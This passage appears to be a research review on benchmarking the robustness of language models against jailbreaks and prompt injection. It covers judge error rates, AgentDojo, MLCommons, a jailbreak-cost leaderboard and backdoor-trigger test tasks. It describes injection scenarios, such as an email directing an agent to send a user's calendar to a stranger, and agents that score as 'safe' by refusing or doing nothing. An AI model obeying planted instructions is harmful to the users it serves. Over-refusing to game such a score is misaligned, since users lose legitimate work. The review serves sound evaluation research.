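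This is the best available support for treating accuracy under attack as a close estimate of robust accuracy, because it compares attack results with true robust accuracy rather than only with other attacks. It applies to networks small enough to solve exactly and to a combination of seven attacks. The error can be much larger when the attacks are poorly suited to the model, as in the more than threefold overestimate for the PGD-trained MNIST network under L2.

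## Whether robustness can be defined and benchmarked for language models

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and many add filters that check prompts and responses.

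Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a response that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. Some organisations call both "prompt injection" and treat jailbreaks as a special case.

Robustness for images is defined by a correct answer, a set of allowed changes, and a measure of success. All three are hard to specify for jailbreaks. Prompt injection attacks can also use almost any text, but their success is much easier to check.

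### From a wrong label to a harmful response

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the attacker's problem in a form that covers both images and text:

maximise d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x),

where f is the model, C(x) is the set of allowed versions of the input x, and d measures how much two outputs differ. For a classifier, d can be 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, which is the comparison behind prediction-change risk. A language model gives a probability distribution over texts of any length, and no agreed formula measures how far two of those differ in meaning. "You should take both pills" and "You should not take both pills" differ by one word but give opposite advice.

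Most researchers therefore drop the comparison and ask only whether the response is harmful. This avoids the dispute over whether to use the label of the original input or the altered one. But harm has no formal definition. People disagree about what counts as harmful, developers have different policies, and non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

A test request may not clearly break the rules it is meant to break. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Chu's group had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities. Chouldechova's group found that, of the ten requests in that category, only one clearly violated OpenAI's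 policy, seven were borderline and two were allowed.

Copyright causes a similar problem. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to withhold it. Schwinn and colleagues object that an overall score then reflects both a model's robustness and what its developer wanted it to refuse.

### Any prompt is allowed

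Image attacks need a limit on how much the image can change, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer. Jailbreaks have no correct answer to preserve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, observe that researchers almost always let the attacker use any prompt. This is realistic, since users can type anything, but it leaves no limit like ε to hold constant when comparing two defences. It also allows an attack to count as a success when the model reveals nothing new, for example when the user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to copy it.

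Researchers could limit the number of words an attacker may insert, delete or replace. Such a limit would have the same two faults as a norm ball. It would allow some edits that reverse a sentence's meaning, such as inserting "not", and exclude paraphrases that change every word but preserve the meaning.

Having no limit on how much an attacker can change the input also removes a useful check on the evaluation. An image attack without this limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is probably faulty. Attacks on language models already have no limit, and Schwinn and colleagues note that they still often fail without a lot of manual work. A jailbreak may therefore fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

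Automated search is also harder for language models, because a program can't change a word slightly the way PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that human attackers outperformed automated ones, which suggests that tests using only automated attacks had overestimated robustness. *Claudini* has since reported that AI agents invented stronger automated attacks.

### Automated judges

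Thousands of responses are too many for experts to read, so most papers rely on a judge, a program that decides from each response whether the attack succeeded. Early judges only checked for standard refusal phrases, so they counted a vague or useless answer as a success if it contained none of them.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes how three widely used benchmarks judge responses:

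- HarmBench uses a language model trained specifically to decide whether a response is an instance of a described harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench gives a general-purpose language model a set of instructions and asks for one overall verdict.
- StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, which scores zero. It then rates how specific and convincing the other answers are, and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

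Mu compared these and three other judges with human labels. On 400 responses that included refusals, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A newer judge, JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, matched them 92.3% of the time. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, a measure that falls when a judge misses successful attacks or counts failed ones as successes.

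The second test used 330 non-refusal responses, of which people counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the 330 correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it called successes were successes. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. Its overall success rate would still have been 26%, close to the true 22%, because most of these 48 errors cancelled out.

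In Mu's experiments, every judge except the HarmBench judge used the same underlying language model, so the results compare methods rather than the judges as released. The underlying model may matter a lot. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy for its judge on its own test set, but no judge in Mu's comparison, including JailMeter's, exceeded 95.2% on that set. Accuracy also depends on which responses are judged. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found 82.0% accuracy for the HarmBench judge on a sample that deliberately included many doubtful cases.

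Judges can also be attacked. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that attacks could make both specialised classifiers and general-purpose models change correct verdicts. Gao recommends testing the judge against human labels in every paper and reporting its errors.

### How a lenient judge changes the score

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

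T·α + F·(1 − α),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of five candidate judges on 921 labelled items. Their paper, *AILuminate Security*, describes a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The last column below applies the formula to a hypothetical case in which 200 of 1,000 responses are truly harmful, so the true success rate is 20%.

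| Candidate judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses counted as harmful | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

Judge 3 is the most lenient in counting attacks as successful. It labels 177 of the 200 harmful responses as harmful, but also 607 of the 800 harmless ones, which gives an attack success rate of 78%. Judge 2 gives a rate of 4% for the same responses. Judge 4 comes closest to the true rate of 20%, but only because the harmful responses it misses nearly cancel out the harmless ones it labels harmful. If half the responses were harmful, it would give a rate of 37%.

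Judges' errors also make improvements look smaller. If a new defence cut the true rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rate would fall from 40% to 35% with judge 1, the one MLCommons chose, and from 78% to 77% with judge 3. Researchers who know T and F can recover the true rate as (measured rate − F)/(T − F), but only if those values are accurate for the particular model and attack.

That condition often fails. In an example by Chouldechova's group, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful responses from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

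The number of attempts can distort a comparison as much as the choice of judge can. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one was scored on a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if a real attacker can keep trying, but a fair comparison must give both methods the same number of attempts.

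### Prompt injection is easier to check

Many prompt injections target agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger. A program can check whether the agent sent the calendar, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.

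AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text where an outsider's text could naturally appear. A program then examines the state of the simulated environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to check that the goal is achievable.

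According to *SecOPD* (2026), the benchmark has 949 pairs and three measures:

- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when the planted instructions are present.
- Attack success is the share of tests in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same test, so the last two measures can both be high.

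A model can have a low attack success rate because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but it had often put off financial actions because the request lacked some detail. To make the test more informative, the researchers then told it that it had enough information to act. *AutoDojo* (2026) mentions a more extreme case from a newer benchmark called AgentDyn, where the CaMeL defence had zero attack success with every model tested, but the agents also completed none of the users' tasks.

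AgentDojo's yes-or-no check counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal with the exact details, so an agent that sends the attacker the wrong amount of money may count as safe. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of five benchmarks for such coarse checks. With these checks, every research team still gets the same result for the same run, which is not true of jailbreak judges.

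### Comparing the shared benchmarks

JailbreakBench is the closest to RobustBench in design. It has a public leaderboard and a fixed scoring procedure, and five of RobustBench's eight designers helped create it. The table compares JailbreakBench with the other benchmarks. The MLCommons row refers to the text-only part of version 0.5, released in October 2025.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Allowed attacks | Judge of success | Usefulness to ordinary users |
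|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of many kinds, including copyright violations | Any prompt | Specially trained classifier | Not part of the attack score |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | Any prompt | General-purpose model, one verdict | Not part of the attack score |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | Any prompt | Refusal check, then ratings of the answer | Not part of the attack score |
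| AgentDojo | 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal | Text planted in data the agent reads | Program that checks the outcome | Share of user tasks completed, with and without attack |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 1,200 requests in 12 categories of hazard | A fixed set of publicly known techniques | General-purpose model, one verdict | Not part of the score |

StrongREJECT's ratings measure usefulness only to the attacker. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would get the best possible score on every jailbreak benchmark in the table. AgentDojo would reveal this failure because the model's utility score would be zero.

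MLCommons tests each request on the model twice, first unaltered and then as part of an attack. Its main result, the resilience gap, is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack. This separates harmful responses caused by the attack from those the model would have given anyway, much as Suggala and colleagues count a mistake as adversarial only if the classifier was right before the input was changed. The gap can't be used alone, however, because a model that always gives harmful answers has a gap of zero.

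MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 anonymous systems. Under attack, 35 of them received a lower grade than before, 29 by one grade and six by two, on a five-point scale. A fall is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the chosen judge wrongly flags about 30% of harmless responses. If it makes more such mistakes on responses to attacks, every system would seem to get worse.

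MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published a method for classifying attacks instead, with the notice "This is not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, by Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), explains that nobody had measured the judge's reliability separately for each family of attacks, so publishing scores could mislead. The next benchmark is supposed to include these measurements, along with attack code that outsiders can check. Waiting was the right decision given how much judge errors can change a score, although it leaves users with a draft.

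A newer benchmark for prompt injection grew out of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes its 2,679 successful attacks, which cover 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. The benchmark's creators published the evaluation software but withheld most of the attacks, and they test other people's models on the full set on request. Withholding the attacks makes it harder for developers to train against the test, but it also means outsiders can't fully check the results. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the benchmark in their own reports. The competition has continued with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

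Language-model defences have also scored lower than claimed under adaptive evaluation. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences with good results on older benchmarks did less well against attacks that adjusted to the defence.

### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They created 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques and had experts put together another 500.

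| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Judge errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between the two pairs of models, and all four faced the same attacks. Cost is also a more meaningful measure than success rate when an attacker can keep trying, because the attacker needs only one method that works. But the dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and for the two strongest models they are only statistical lower limits.

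A universal jailbreak may exist even if a test of 1,000 attacks finds none. If the attacks were a simple random sample, up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be universal. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000, though many would be nearly identical. The test also leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are the closest equivalent of adaptive attacks on image classifiers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly describes the test as a minimum standard, not proof that a model is secure.

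An overall score can hide that a model improved in one area but not in others. The experts found ten universal attacks for biological threats against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four areas.

### Closed models that change

Anyone can download a model from RobustBench's collection and repeat a test years later. But many of the most widely used language models are closed, so outsiders can only send prompts to the developer's servers. The developer can change the model or its filters at any time without announcing it.

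If a jailbreak works on 60% of requests in March and 20% in June, the developer may have made the model more robust, added a filter or blocked that one prompt, and outsiders can't tell which. If another team tests a different jailbreak in June and gets 40%, nobody can tell whether the new jailbreak is better or worse than the first one was in March. Using a closed model as the judge causes the same problem, because the scores can change even if the tested model doesn't.

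Careful records make results somewhat easier to reproduce. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo and lists their exact identifiers and access dates. It also analyses saved logs, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, but they can't repeat the test once a developer has withdrawn or altered a model.

Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period. They also want academics to work mainly on open models, which anyone can download, and reviewers to discourage attacks without public code. Outsiders can keep an open model and its defences fixed, but even its results are not perfectly repeatable, since some of the software that runs it introduces small random differences.

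Rando and colleagues complained that few open models could use tools well enough to be tested for prompt injection. This is less of a problem now. *AutoPI*, for example, ran all 949 AgentDojo pairs on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Results on open models still don't show how secure a company's complete system is, including its private filters and monitoring.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were. They start from the premise that robustness to small changes in an image is still unsolved after a decade of work, even though researchers could state the problem exactly, attack it with gradients and count the errors. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, helped to defeat many of the failed image defences.

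Jailbreaks lack all three advantages. Without a formal goal or a bounded set of attacks, designers can't train against the worst case, as adversarial training tries to do, or prove that no attack exists. Instead, they train on known attacks, add filters, or randomly alter prompts, but none of these methods gives a precise guarantee. Prompt injection has a clearer goal, but the attacker can still write almost anything, and realistic test environments take a lot of work to build.

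Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views.

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers should state whether a paper studies real security or aims at scientific understanding, and that the second aim needs well-defined problems. If researchers can't solve those, they argue, there is little hope of solving vaguer ones. This responds to the objection that norm balls were only a toy problem, and that the work may be harder now because the field has finally turned to the right problem, real attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real weakness is valuable even without an exact definition of harm.

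Jailbreaks should arguably be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier must tell cats from dogs. The counterargument is that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to check that a model never reveals it. Some defences look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model, but similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks.

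Rando and colleagues respond to the argument that several layers of protection may be enough. They agree that filters and monitoring have protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems, and that hiding weaknesses from researchers has led to serious security failures before.

Rando and colleagues say that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security has barely improved and poor evaluations make progress difficult to see. As models become more capable, even rare successful attacks matter more.

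The FAR.AI results strengthen the last two views. Two companies' models withstood 1,500 attacks, including hundreds that worked reliably against competitors' models, and Timm and colleagues recommend that the other companies use layered filters and monitoring. The two companies' results are measurable progress against known techniques, so the title of the paper by Rando and colleagues goes too far. Their narrower claim about the worst case still stands, because the leaderboard tests a fixed set of attacks.

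### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and propose separating two questions that jailbreak tests mix together: whether a response is harmful, and whether an attacker can make a model do something it was trained not to do. Researchers can study the second question without using a dangerous task.

One of their examples is a set of requests that explicitly tell the model to use slurs. A program can compare each response with a list of words, which is much easier than judging harm. Another is a model trained to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. With a limit on the length of the prompt, which Rando and colleagues mention as a possible toy problem, the attacker's task becomes almost as exact as the one for images:

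find a prompt p of at most k tokens that maximises Pr[the response to p contains the key].

The researchers know that a successful prompt exists because they planted the trigger, so if an attack fails, its search was too weak. The 2022 test that planted adversarial examples in image models used the same idea. Attackers can also measure their progress before they succeed by tracking the probability the model assigns to the key.

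Such tasks could play the role for language models that MNIST played for image classifiers. A filter that deletes every word on the list would get a perfect score on the slur test without making the model more robust, just as rounding pixels did on MNIST. A benchmark would have to exclude such filters, as RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, or use them only as a baseline that other defences must beat.

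Schwinn and colleagues list three objections to their own proposal. Simple tasks may miss weaknesses that appear only in complete systems, and people have found important weaknesses by studying real products. Narrow tasks might also ignore new defences that use the meaning of text, such as filters that check the response. And models may improve so quickly that results on small open models become irrelevant. They present their proposal as an addition to realistic tests, not a replacement, which answers the first two objections but not the third.

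The hidden-key task is better suited to comparing attacks than defences, because it shows whether a search method can find a prompt that is known to exist. For defences, AgentDojo already offers much of what Schwinn and colleagues ask for, since a program checks the result and the tasks resemble real work. Its weakness is that a team can choose to run only the standard planted instructions and report a score that a better attack would lower.
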